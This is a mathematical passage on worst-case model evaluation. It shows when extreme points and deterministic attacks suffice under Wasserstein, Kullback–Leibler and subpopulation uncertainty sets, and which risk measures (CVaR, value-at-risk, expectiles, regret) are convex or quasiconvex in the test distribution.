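One direction is quick. If $P=\lambda Q+(1-\lambda)Q'$ is a proper mixture, then $\lambda Q(A)\le P(A)$ for every $A$, so $Q$ satisfies the condition with $C=1/\lambda$. For the other direction, suppose such a $Q$ exists, and let $\varepsilon=1/C$. Then $P$ is the midpoint of

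$$P+\varepsilon(Q-P)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P-\varepsilon(Q-P).$$

Both lie in the affine set, since they are on the line through $P$ and $Q$. The first is a mixture of $P$ and $Q$, so it is a probability distribution. The second has total probability 1, and it is never negative because

$$(1+\varepsilon)P(A)-\varepsilon Q(A)\;\ge\;(1+\varepsilon)P(A)-P(A)\;=\;\varepsilon P(A)\;\ge\;0.$$

So both are in $\mathcal{M}$, and $P$ is not extreme.

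The two cameras show why the density has to be bounded. The uniform distribution is an even mixture of the two, and its density relative to the first camera is $1/(2x)$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0. Any step from the first camera directly away from the uniform distribution, however small, would make some probabilities near $x=0$ negative. The first camera is therefore an extreme point even though the uniform distribution covers the same range.

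The bound on the number of attacks now follows by counting equations. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of distributions for which the averages of $f_1,\dots,f_n$ have given values, and suppose that $P$ gives positive probability to $n+2$ disjoint sets of attacks, $A_1,\dots,A_{n+2}$. We look for numbers $c_1,\dots,c_{n+2}$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_j c_j\,P(A_j)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j c_j\int_{A_j}f_i\,dP=0\quad\text{for }i=1,\dots,n.$$

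These are $n+1$ linear equations in $n+2$ unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. Multiply the probabilities within each $A_j$ by $1+\varepsilon c_j$, with $\varepsilon$ small enough that every factor is between 0 and 2. The first equation keeps the total probability at 1, and the others keep the averages at their required values. The result is another member of $\mathcal{M}$ whose density relative to $P$ is at most 2, so $P$ is not extreme. An extreme point therefore cannot give positive probability to more than $n+1$ disjoint sets, so on ordinary spaces of attacks it uses at most $n+1$ attacks.

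In the cost example, the distribution that uses the three attacks with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 also costs 3 on average. Moving probability from the second attack equally to the other two, or doing the reverse, leaves the average cost unchanged. Going as far as possible in each direction gives the even mix and the pure second attack. The original distribution is their midpoint, and its success rate of 32.5% is midway between their rates of 35% and 30%.

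The proof assumes fixed averages, but the example has an upper limit. The bound still holds because an extreme point of a set is also extreme in any smaller convex set that contains it. If $P$ is an extreme point under upper limits, we can fix every average at its value under $P$, and $P$ remains extreme. *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (Dytso, Goldenbaum and colleagues, 2022) states Winkler's theorem directly for upper limits. However, not every mixture of $n+1$ attacks is extreme under upper limits. For example, a mix of the first two attacks is not extreme because it lies between two corners of the triangle.

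For expected loss, the reduction to extreme points does not require a compact set. Henrion and colleagues prove that the supremum over the extreme points equals the supremum over the whole set if the loss is bounded above, the allowed averages form a closed convex set, and every point mass was available before the averages were restricted. They do not show that any distribution reaches the supremum.

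An evaluator should check whether a cost limit applies to the average or to each attempt. If each attempt may cost at most 3 units, the third attack is unavailable, the extreme points are the other two attacks, and the worst-case success rate is 30%. If the adversary instead has 6 units to spend across two attempts, they can use the first attack once and the third once, without randomising. This gives 0.7 expected successes, compared with 0.6 from using the second attack twice. So randomisation helps when the limit is on average cost, but a fixed schedule can do equally well if the adversary has several attempts and can carry over unspent money.

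Engineers use Winkler's theorem to certify the safety of physical systems. Jin and Sun (2025), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*, compute the highest and lowest failure probabilities consistent with partial information about a system's inputs. The system is certifiably safe if the highest probability is within the tolerance, and certifiably unsafe if the lowest exceeds it. Otherwise, the information is not enough to decide.

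Jin and Sun assume that the inputs are independent. The allowed joint distributions do not form a convex set under this assumption, but the failure probability is still affine in each input's distribution when the others are fixed, so the reduction works one input at a time. If the engineer divides an input's range into $K$ intervals and knows the probability of each interval and the averages of the first $r$ powers of the input over it, then distributions on at most $K(r+1)$ values of that input are enough to find the worst case. These numbers multiply across inputs. Their largest example, a ballistic impact, has ten inputs, and even four values for each would give more than a million combinations. To avoid running them all, they estimate the failure probability from a sample, which reduces the computation by up to a factor of 100 with an error below 1%.

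### Wasserstein balls

An evaluator with $N$ test inputs may want to allow every distribution that is close to the data, including distributions over new inputs. The Wasserstein distance measures closeness by the cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other. Moving a share $m$ of the probability over a distance $d$ costs $m\,d^p$, where $p\ge1$ is a number that the evaluator chooses. The distance between $Q$ and $P$ is

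$$W_p(Q,P)=\inf_{\gamma}\left(\int d(x,x')^p\,d\gamma(x,x')\right)^{1/p},$$

where each plan $\gamma$ specifies how much probability goes from each point $x$ of $P$ to each point $x'$ of $Q$. The Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ contains all $Q$ within distance $r$ of the data. The limit applies to the total cost, so the adversary can move a few inputs a long way and leave the rest alone. An attacker with a separate limit for each input cannot do this.

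Suppose there are ten images, a classifier fails on an image only if the adversary moves it by at least 1, and the average movement may not exceed 0.25 (with $p=1$). The total movement is then at most 2.5. A deterministic adversary can move two images by 1, for a failure rate of 20%. A randomised adversary can also move a third image by 1 with probability 1/2, which raises the expected failure rate to 25%.

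Mathematicians have lowered in steps the bound on how many atoms (points with positive probability) an extreme distribution in the ball can have. Wozabal proved in *A Framework for Optimization under Ambiguity* (2012) that every extreme point has at most $N+3$ atoms if the inputs form a compact metric space. Owhadi and Scovel lowered this to $N+2$ and removed the need for compactness in *Extreme points of a ball about a measure with finite support* (2018). They applied Winkler's theorem to the plans. A plan must satisfy $N$ constraints that fix how much probability leaves each data point, as well as the limit on total cost, so $n=N+1$ and an extreme plan has at most $N+2$ atoms. They also showed that every extreme point of the ball comes from an extreme plan. Wozabal's indirect argument needed one more function, so it allowed one more atom.

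Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021), in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*, prove that if the loss does not grow too fast with distance, some distribution that maximizes the expected loss has at most $N+1$ atoms. They credit this bound first to Gao and Kleywegt. The bound does not cover every extreme point. An evaluator who uses another convex risk needs a bound that does, because Bauer's principle does not specify which extreme point is the worst.

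An observation in the proof by Yue and colleagues nevertheless closes the gap. The probabilities leaving the $N$ data points must add up to 1, so one of the constraints on them is redundant. Dropping it gives $n=N$ in Winkler's theorem, so every extreme plan has at most $N+1$ atoms. Owhadi and Scovel's result about plans then gives the same bound for every extreme point of the ball. Their own list of candidates still includes plans that split two data points, but this bound rules those plans out.

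Each of the $N$ data points must send its probability somewhere, which uses at least $N$ of the $N+1$ atoms in a plan, so at most one data point can have two destinations. To see this directly, suppose a plan splits two images, each between a nearby destination and a distant one. The adversary could send slightly more of the first image to its distant destination and slightly less of the second, keeping the total transport cost the same, or make the opposite change. The original plan is the midpoint of the two resulting plans, so it is not extreme.

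For expected loss, an evaluator can usually ignore the remaining split. If the adversary sends the whole split image to whichever of its two destinations has the lower cost, the total cost does not rise, and the expected loss falls by at most that image's probability times the range of the loss. With 10,000 equally weighted images and a loss of 0 or 1, the drop is at most 0.01 percentage points. With ten images it can reach ten points, and in the example it is five. If the loss is concave in the input, no split is necessary.

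### Subpopulations of a minimum size

When the adversary can choose any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data distribution $P$, as in the evaluation by Li and colleagues, the uncertainty set contains every $Q$ whose density relative to $P$ is at most $1/\alpha$. A density of $1/\alpha$ for a given type of person means that the subpopulation includes everyone of that type, and a density of 0 means that it includes none of them.

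If $P$ has no atoms, the extreme points are exactly the plain subsets of probability $\alpha$. Suppose the density of $Q$ is strictly between 0 and $1/\alpha$ for a positive share of people. Then for some $\delta>0$, the density is between $\delta$ and $1/\alpha-\delta$ on a group with positive probability. Since $P$ has no atoms, we can split this group into two halves of equal probability. Raising the density by $\delta$ in one half and lowering it by $\delta$ in the other gives an allowed subpopulation, and so does the reverse. $Q$ is the midpoint of these two subpopulations, so it is not an extreme point. A plain subset is never the midpoint of two different allowed subpopulations, because its density is always 0 or $1/\alpha$, and two densities between these limits can average to one of them only if both are equal to it.

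A finite data set has atoms, so an extreme subpopulation may include one data point only partly. Li and colleagues studied models that predict warfarin doses, using the records of 4,788 patients. Five percent of 4,788 is 239.4, so if we treat each record as one atom, an extreme subpopulation contains 239 patients with full weight and one more with 40% of that weight. Rounding up to 240 whole patients changes the worst average loss by less than 1/240 of the range of the losses.

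There are very many such subsets, but for expected loss the evaluator does not have to search them. The worst subset consists of the people with the highest losses, so the evaluator can sort people by loss and average over the top share $\alpha$, which gives the CVaR of the loss.

The evaluator still has to decide what the adversary may use to select people. If the adversary can select individual cases by their outcomes, the worst subset consists of the model's mistakes. Classifiers with 60% and 90% accuracy would then both have an error rate of 100% on their worst 5%. Li and colleagues avoid this by letting the adversary select only on chosen attributes, such as age or region. They estimate the average loss for people with the same attributes, then average those estimates over the worst share of people.

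The warfarin experiment compared linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees, and let the adversary select on all of the models' inputs. The simple linear model performed about as well as the others at every subpopulation size, but all four did badly on small subpopulations. At $\alpha=5\%$, the loss was up to six times the average.

They also compared four classifiers of satellite images. On images from 2013 or earlier, all four had accuracies between 59% and 61%, but a classifier based on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, did best on the worst-subpopulation estimates. On images from 2016 to 2018, that classifier's accuracy was 56%, against 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, the region with the lowest accuracy, it was 38%, against 31% to 33%. This is good evidence that a worst-case test can distinguish models that an average cannot,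 although it comes from a single data set.

Marchenko and Somov apply the same idea to whole groups by averaging over the worst quarter of them, which means the worst two when there are eight identities. They tried 33 prompts on MultiNLI. Accuracy on the worst genre differed significantly from the starting prompt's for only 2 of them, while the average over the worst quarter differed significantly for 10. The average is less noisy, but they do not consider it a remedy, because it ranks the prompts in almost the same order as the overall mean.

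### Kullback–Leibler balls

Another common way to limit the adversary is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) treats as one of a larger family of divergences. When $P$ gives the data points probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ and $Q$ gives them $q_1,\dots,q_N$, the divergence is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is zero when $Q=P$ and grows as $Q$ moves away from $P$. The Kullback–Leibler ball of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ with $D(Q\,\|\,P)\le r$. As *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) proves in passing, a distribution with finite divergence from a data set can only reweight the points in it. So the adversary cannot introduce a new attack, although it could in a Wasserstein ball.

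The divergence is strictly convex in $Q$, a fact that *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses in control theory. Strict convexity means that the divergence of a proper mixture is strictly less than the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. If $Q$ were a proper mixture of two different members of the ball, then

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)<(1-\lambda)D(Q_1\,\|\,P)+\lambda D(Q_2\,\|\,P)\le r.$$

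So no distribution at the full allowed divergence $r$ can be a proper mixture of others in the ball, and every such distribution is an extreme point, like the points on the curved edge of a disc.

Bauer's principle still holds here, but with 10,000 data points it only narrows the search from the ball, which has 9,999 dimensions, to its boundary, which has 9,998. The extreme points are also far from deterministic. With two equally likely data points and $r=0.1$, they are the two distributions that put about 72% of the probability on one point and 28% on the other. For $N$ equally weighted points, the point masses become the extreme points again only if $r$ is at least $\log N$ (about 9.2 for 10,000 points), but the ball then contains every distribution over the data, so it no longer limits which one the adversary can choose.

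For expected loss, the evaluator can use a different shortcut. A standard inequality states that for every $\tau>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\tau\,D(Q\,\|\,P)+\tau\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big],$$

with equality when $q_i$ is proportional to $p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on data point $i$. If some $\tau$ makes the divergence of this reweighted distribution exactly $r$, then no member of the ball has a higher expected loss. The evaluator has to search over only one number, $\tau$, instead of thousands of probabilities.

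Suppose a model fails on 10% of test cases and $r=0.1$. The worst distribution in the ball keeps every test case but multiplies the weight of each failed case by about 2.6 and the weight of each other case by about 0.83, which raises the failure rate to about 26%.

The last column of the table shows how much of the worst-case expected loss an evaluator can miss by testing only deterministic choices.

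| Uncertainty set | Extreme points | What deterministic tests can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All distributions over a set of attacks | Point masses | Nothing |
| Mixtures of $K$ fixed groups | Some or all of the $K$ groups | Nothing, if each test covers a whole group |
| Distributions with $n$ limits on averages | Mixtures of at most $n+1$ attacks | Possibly a lot; 5 percentage points in the cost example |
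| Wasserstein ball around $N$ data points | Distributions with at most $N+1$ atoms, which split at most one data point | At most one data point's probability times the range of the loss |
| Subpopulations with a share of at least $\alpha$ | Plain subsets if the data distribution has no atoms; otherwise at most one atom is partly included | Nothing without atoms; very little in a large data set |
| Kullback–Leibler ball of radius $r<\log N$ around $N$ equally weighted data points | Every distribution with divergence exactly $r$ | Everything, since the ball contains no point masses |

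## Which measures of risk are convex in the test distribution

Bauer's principle requires a risk measure to be convex in the test distribution, but the "convex risk measures" studied in finance are convex in the loss. These two properties usually conflict. CVaR, for instance, is convex in the loss but concave in the distribution, so an adversary who chooses between attacks at random can sometimes raise CVaR above its value for every single attack.

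### Averaging losses and tossing a coin

A risk measure $R$ is convex in the loss if, for any two random losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$R\big(\lambda L_1+(1-\lambda)L_2\big)\le\lambda R(L_1)+(1-\lambda)R(L_2).$$

Suppose a company splits each day's requests evenly between two chatbots, so its loss is the average of their losses. A bad day for one chatbot may be an ordinary day for the other, so the average tends to vary less than either loss. If a risk measure is convex in the loss, the risk of the average loss is never higher than the average of the two chatbots' separate risks.

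With a mixture of distributions, the company instead tosses a coin each morning, gives all the requests to one chatbot, and bears that chatbot's full loss. Acciaio and Svindland (2013) point out in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?* that the toss is itself a risk factor, so there is no reason to expect it to reduce the risk.

Attacks A (a loss of 10 in 5% of cases) and B (always a loss of 5) from the first section show the difference. The CVaR over the worst 10% of cases is 5 for each. The average of the two losses is 7.5 with probability 5% and 2.5 otherwise, so its CVaR is also 5. But if the adversary chooses between A and B with a fair coin, the loss is 10 in 2.5% of cases and 5 in another 50%. A quarter of the worst 10% of cases have a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of 5, so the CVaR is 6.25.

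A convex risk measure must also never fall when the loss rises in every outcome, and it must rise by $c$ when a constant loss $c$ is added to every outcome. The results below also assume law invariance, meaning that the measure depends only on the distribution of the loss.

### Expected loss is the only exception

Acciaio and Svindland prove that almost no risk measure is convex in both senses. They work with payoffs, where larger numbers are better, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs. Their result covers all random losses with a finite mean, on a probability space without atoms. It assumes that $R$ is law-invariant and that:

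- The risk of a certain loss $c$ is $c$.
- Spreading out a loss without changing its mean never lowers the risk. Formally, $R(L)\ge R(L')$ whenever $\mathbb{E}[h(L)]\ge\mathbb{E}[h(L')]$ for every convex function $h$.
- $R$ is lower semicontinuous. If $\mathbb{E}|L_n-L|$ tends to 0, then $R(L)$ is at most the lower limit of the $R(L_n)$.

If such a measure is also convex in the distribution, then $R(L)=\mathbb{E}[L]$ for every loss.

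To prove this, compare $L$ with a certain loss of the same mean. $L$ is at least as spread out, so

$$R(L)\ge R(\mathbb{E}[L])=\mathbb{E}[L].$$

Now suppose that $L$ takes only the values $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. Its distribution is a mixture of certain losses, so convexity in the distribution gives

$$R(L)\le\sum_i p_i\,R(\ell_i)=\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i=\mathbb{E}[L].$$

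The two inequalities together force $R(L)=\mathbb{E}[L]$. For a general loss $L$, choose losses $L_n$ that take finitely many values and converge to $L$. Lower semicontinuity then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\lim_n\mathbb{E}[L_n]=\lim_n R(L_n)\ge R(L)\ge\mathbb{E}[L],$$

so equality holds again.

Every law-invariant, lower semicontinuous convex risk measure satisfies the condition on spreading, by an earlier theorem that Acciaio and Svindland cite. If the risk of no loss is 0, the rule about adding a fixed loss makes the risk of $c$ equal to $c$. As a corollary, expected loss is the only such measure that is convex in the distribution. Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, report the same conflict for a wider class, in which only multiples of the expected value are convex in both senses.

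This leaves an evaluator two ways to keep using Bauer's principle. They can use a measure that is only quasiconvex in the distribution, which is enough on a convex set, or they can measure something that does not satisfy the finance conditions, such as bias or regret.

### Tail averages are concave

Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, give a short reason why CVaR is concave in the distribution. For the worst share $\alpha$ of cases,

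$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Q)=\min_t\left\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(L-t)_+\big]\right\},$$

where $(L-t)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold $t$, or 0 if it does not. For a fixed $t$, the expression in braces is affine in $Q$, and a minimum of affine functions is concave. A mixture has to use one threshold for all its attacks, while each attack on its own can use the threshold that makes its expression smallest.

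The same argument shows that any measure that is a minimum of expectations under $Q$ is concave in $Q$. Variance is an example, since it equals the minimum over $t$ of $\mathbb{E}_Q[(L-t)^2]$. Spectral risk measures, which average CVaR over several values of $\alpha$, are also concave. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (Zou, 2026) proves concavity for a family that includes CVaR and measures that can give more weight to the largest losses in the tail.

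Acciaio and Svindland have another proof, which uses the coin toss directly. It applies to measures that are additive for losses that rise and fall together, as CVaR is. Let one random number determine both losses, so that a high loss from one attack coincides with a high loss from the other, and toss the coin independently. Replacing the coin toss by its average effect removes some of the spread, and therefore

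$$R\big(\lambda Q_1+(1-\lambda)Q_2\big)\ge R\big(\lambda L_1+(1-\lambda)L_2\big)=\lambda R(Q_1)+(1-\lambda)R(Q_2).$$

For a fair coin toss between A and B, the left side is 6.25 and the other two expressions are 5.

Acciaio and Svindland construct convex risk measures that are not concave in the distribution. Some of these are even coherent, meaning that they also double when every loss doubles. On a space without atoms, any law-invariant coherent measure is a supremum of spectral risk measures, which are concave in the distribution, but a supremum of concave functions need not be concave.

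We can now solve the example completely. If the adversary uses A with probability $w$ and B otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{10\%}=\begin{cases}5+2.5\,w & \text{if } w\le 18/19,\\[2pt] 50-45\,w & \text{if } w\ge 18/19.\end{cases}$$

As $w$ rises to $18/19$, losses of 10 replace losses of 5 in the worst 10% of cases, and the CVaR rises to its maximum of $140/19$, or about 7.37. At that point, only 10% of cases cause any loss. Beyond it, cases with no loss enter the tail and the CVaR falls quickly. An evaluator who tested A and B separately would report 5 and understate the worst-case CVaR by nearly a third.

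The variance also peaks at a mixture. It is 4.75 for A and 0 for B, but a mixture that uses A with probability $w$ has variance $25w-20.25w^2$, which peaks at about 7.72 when $w$ is about 0.62. Some of that variance comes from uncertainty about which attack the adversary will use.

Concavity helps someone who wants to minimise risk, because the negative of a concave function is convex. In *Distributional dynamic risk measures in Markov decision processes*, Cheng and Jaimungal (2022) prove that if a mixture is never less risky than the safer of its two parts, a decision-maker can always find an optimal action without randomising, under assumptions that include a compact set of available actions. So a developer who chooses between two defences by CVaR does not need to randomise, although an adversary who chooses between two attacks may gain by doing so.

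### When the only outcomes are success and failure

If each attempt either succeeds or fails, the conflict disappears. The loss is 1 or 0, so the failure rate $p$ of the model determines the whole distribution, and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min(p/\alpha,\,1).$$

Shapiro and Li give this formula, although they mistakenly define its variable as the probability of a loss of 0. The formula is concave in $p$ but never falls as $p$ rises. A mixture's failure rate is at most that of its strongest attack, so its CVaR is at most that attack's CVaR. The same holds for every measure that never falls as the failure rate rises, so an evaluator who uses such a measure and records only whether each attack worked can test attacks one at a time. The variance, $p(1-p)$, can fall as $p$ rises. It is 0.09 for attacks that succeed in 10% or 90% of attempts, but 0.25 for an even mixture of the two.

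With three possible losses, such as 0, 5 and 10, the problem returns. Wang and Wu show this for measures of the form

$$R(L)=\int_0^\infty h\big(P(L>x)\big)\,dx,$$

written here for losses that are never negative. The function $h$ starts at $h(0)=0$ and controls how much weight the measure gives to rare large losses. Expected loss corresponds to $h(p)=p$, and CVaR to $h(p)=\min(p/\alpha,1)$. With only two possible losses, $R$ is quasiconvex in the distribution if $h$ is quasiconvex, and every increasing $h$ is. But if the adversary can produce every distribution over some three losses and $h$ is continuous, then $R$ is quasiconvex only if $h$ is convex. An increasing convex $h$ gives small losses at least as much weight as large ones, which is the opposite of what CVaR does. So even the weaker version of Bauer's principle does not cover CVaR or any other spectral measure that gives extra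 weight to the largest losses.

### Measures that quasiconvexity rescues

Several common measures are quasiconvex in the distribution for the same reason. For each level $c$, the risk is at least $c$ exactly when some average reaches a bound:

$$R(Q)\ge c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}_Q[h_c]\ge b_c.$$

If a mixture satisfies the condition on the right, at least one of its parts does too, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. If $h_c$ is also bounded and upper semicontinuous in the attack, $R$ is upper semicontinuous in $Q$.

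The entropic risk measure is one example. It is

$$R(Q)=\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{\theta L}\big],$$

where a larger $\theta>0$ gives more weight to large losses. It is at least $c$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{\theta L}]\ge e^{\theta c}$. Cheng and Jaimungal note that it is concave in the distribution, since the logarithm is concave. But the logarithm is also increasing, so no mixture exceeds its worst part. With $\theta=1$, the measure is about 7.01 for A, 5 for B and 6.44 for an even mixture. The mixture is above the average of the two attacks but below A.

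The entropic measure belongs to a larger class, as *Large deviations for risk measures in finite mixture models* (2017) notes. A shortfall risk measure starts from an increasing function $u$ and a tolerance $b$, and reports the smallest $m$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[u(L-m)]\le b.$$

We can think of $m$ as how much every loss would have to fall for the average of $u$ to become tolerable. If $u$ is continuous and strictly increasing, the risk is at least $c$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}_Q[u(L-c)]\ge b$. Choosing $u(x)=e^{\theta x}$ and $b=1$ gives the entropic measure.

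Another choice gives the expectile, which *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019) compares with CVaR. Here $b=0$, and $u(x)$ is $\tau x$ for positive $x$ and $(1-\tau)x$ for negative $x$. The expectile is therefore the number $m$ that solves

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(L-m)_+\big]=(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(m-L)_+\big].$$

For A at $\tau=95\%$, the equation is $0.95\times0.05\,(10-m)=0.05\times0.95\,m$, so $m=5$. B and every mixture of A and B also have an expectile of 5. Both attacks have a CVaR of 5 too, but their mixtures have a higher CVaR.

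Statisticians study this difference because it affects how they can check forecasts. They call a measure elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the measure's true value. *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) gives Osband's proof that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable measure, all their mixtures have that value too. A forecast's expected score under a mixture is a weighted average of its expected scores under the two distributions, so a forecast that is best under both is also best under the mixture. A and B are therefore enough to prove that CVaR is not elicitable.

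A measure with Osband's property, such as any elicitable measure, is quasiconvex in the distribution if it never falls when losses rise and rises by $c$ when every loss rises by $c$. If attack 1 is less risky than attack 2, adding a suitable constant to all of attack 1's losses makes the two risks equal. By Osband's property, every mixture of the two then has that same risk. Removing the constant cannot raise the mixture's risk, so the original mixture is no riskier than attack 2.

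Few such measures exist. Weber proved in 2006 that, under some additional conditions, only shortfall risk measures have a closely related property. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (2014) relaxes those conditions for convex risk measures. Ziegel proved that certain expectiles, including expected loss, are the only elicitable law-invariant coherent measures. An evaluator who wants a coherent measure that responds to rare large losses and does not require a search over mixtures can therefore use an expectile.

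### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk shows the difference between the two kinds of convexity most clearly, because it is quasiconvex in the distribution but not convex in the loss. Suppose two chatbots each cause a loss of 10 on 6% of days, but never on the same day. If value-at-risk is the smallest loss level exceeded on at most 10% of days, it is 0 for each chatbot. If the company splits its requests evenly between them, it loses 5 on 12% of days, so diversifying raises its value-at-risk to 5. If it instead tosses a coin each morning to choose one chatbot for the day, it loses 10 on 6% of days, and its value-at-risk is still 0.

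There are two conventions for the quantile when the probability of exceeding some loss level is exactly $\alpha$. The left quantile is the smallest $x$ with $P(L\le x)\ge1-\alpha$, and the right quantile is the smallest $x$ with $P(L\le x)>1-\alpha$. At the mixture of A and B with $w=18/19$, exactly 90% of cases cause no loss, so the left quantile is 0 and the right quantile is 5.

Wang and Wu show that both are quasiconvex in the distribution, but only the right quantile is upper semicontinuous. It is at least $c$ exactly when

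$$Q(L\ge c)\ge\alpha,$$

and weak convergence cannot make the probability of a closed set, such as all losses of at least $c$, drop suddenly at the limit. This condition has the same form as the release threshold in the proof of the quasiconvex theorem.

With the left quantile, a worst attack may not exist. Suppose an attack of strength $t$ between 0 and 1 causes a loss of $1+t$ with probability $20-10t$ percent and no loss otherwise. At the 10% level, the left quantile is $1+t$ for every $t<1$ but falls to 0 at $t=1$, so no attack attains the supremum of 2. The right quantile equals 2 at $t=1$. Under either convention, allowing the adversary to use any distribution over the attacks leaves the supremum unchanged, because a mixture whose loss exceeds $c$ with probability above $\alpha$ must include an attack whose loss does too.

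An evaluator should not choose value-at-risk just because it is easy to maximise. At the 10% level it is 0 for attack A, however large A's rare loss may be. Shapiro and Li show that a concave measure behaves very differently. If a measure $R$ is concave in the distribution and gives a certain loss $\kappa$ the risk $\kappa$, then

$$R\big((1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon\,\delta_\kappa\big)\ge(1-\varepsilon)R(P)+\varepsilon\kappa,$$

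where $\delta_\kappa$ is the distribution of that certain loss. A large enough loss can move such a measure by any amount, even if it occurs in very few cases. In statistics this is a lack of robustness, but Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some authors see it as an advantage. For an evaluator who worries about rare disasters, it probably is one. The entropic measure combines this sensitivity with quasiconvexity.

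Some variants of value-at-risk are not quasiconvex. An evaluator might tolerate a 10% chance of a small loss but only a 1% chance of a large one. A Lambda-quantile allows for this by replacing the fixed level $1-\alpha$ with a function $\Lambda(x)$ of the loss. Suppose $\Lambda$ is 90% below a loss of 5 and 99% at 5 and above, and the Lambda-quantile is the smallest $x$ with $P(L\le x)>\Lambda(x)$. It is 0 for A and 5 for B, but 10 for an even mixture, because only 97.5% of the mixture's losses are 5 or less.

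According to *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026), Bellini and Peri proved that Lambda-quantiles keep Osband's property if $\Lambda$ is decreasing, but an evaluator who sets a stricter limit on larger losses needs an increasing $\Lambda$. A safer choice for that evaluator is the supremum of all $x$ with $P(L\le x)\le\Lambda(x)$. This supremum is quasiconvex because it is at most $c$ exactly when $P(L\le x)>\Lambda(x)$ for every $x$ above $c$. For A alone, it is already 10.

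### Ratios of averages

Many evaluation scores are ratios, such as the share of attempted questions that a model answers wrongly. If $g$ is 1 for a wrong answer and $k$ is 1 for any answer, with both 0 otherwise, this score is $\mathbb{E}_Q[g]/\mathbb{E}_Q[k]$. When the denominator is positive for every $Q$ considered, the score is at most $c$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}_Q[g-ck]\le0$. This condition is linear in $Q$, so the score is quasiconvex.

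Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions on one topic and gets 8 wrong, so 10% of its answers are wrong. On another topic, it answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, so 50% of its answers are wrong. Across both topics, it answers 100 questions and gets 18 wrong, so 18% of its answers are wrong. This is between 10% and 50%, but below their average of 30%.

A sum of two ratios can break the rule. Balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy, averages the error rates on positive and negative examples. Suppose 90% of group 1 are positive examples, and the model misclassifies 40% of those but none of the negative ones. Group 2 is the same with positive and negative swapped. Balanced error is 20% in each group. In an even mixture, the positive examples come mostly from group 1 and the negative ones mostly from group 2, so the model misclassifies 36% of each, and balanced error is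 36%. Testing only the separate groups would therefore underestimate the worst-case balanced error by almost half.

### Objectives that really are convex

Some objectives are convex in the distribution without being risk measures in the financial sense. A simple example is absolute bias, $|\mathbb{E}_Q[f(X)-Y]|$, where $f(X)$ is the model's prediction and $Y$ the true value. It is convex in $Q$ because it is the absolute value of an affine function of $Q$. If a model recommends doses that are 5 units too high for one group of patients and 5 units too low for another, the absolute bias is 5 in each group but 0 in an even mixture, so an evaluator who tested only the mixture would miss the bias in both groups.

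Divergence from a reference is also convex in $Q$. Suppose an approved version of a chatbot refuses half of a set of requests, and a new version refuses 90% under one attack and 10% under another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new pattern of refusals from the approved one is about 0.37 under each attack and 0 under an even mixture of the two. Convexity holds because the distribution of the chatbot's responses is affine in $Q$ and the divergence is convex in that distribution. If there are finitely many types of response and the approved version sometimes gives each of them, the divergence is also continuous in the distribution of responses.

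Regret measures how much better the best alternative model would have done. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a finite list of alternatives, and write $\ell_f$ and $\ell_g$ for the losses of the tested model $f$ and an alternative $g$. Then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(Q)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_f]-\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_g]=\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_f-\ell_g].$$

Each average on the right is affine in $Q$, and a maximum of affine functions is convex. If the losses are bounded and continuous, regret is continuous too. When the adversary can choose any distribution over a compact set of inputs, Bauer's principle gives

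$$\max_Q\mathrm{Regret}(Q)=\max_x\Big\{\ell_f(x)-\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ell_g(x)\Big\}.$$

The evaluator can therefore search single inputs. But the minimum on the right may be attained by a different rival for each input. Suppose the tested model gets all of 100 questions wrong, and each of 100 rivals answers a different question correctly and misses the rest. The regret on any single question is 1, the maximum, although each rival is only one percentage point more accurate on the whole set. Regret on single questions is therefore misleading when the evaluator is deciding whether to replace the model. It makes more sense to use an uncertainty set made of mixtures of whole groups or of large subpopulations, and to search the extreme points of that set.

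### Finding the worst CVaR with thresholds

An evaluator who wants to use CVaR can still avoid searching over mixtures. The formula with thresholds turns the worst case into a maximum over $Q$ of a minimum over $t$. The expression inside is affine in $Q$ and convex in $t$, and if losses lie between 0 and $M$, so does a best threshold. A standard minimax theorem then allows us to swap the order:

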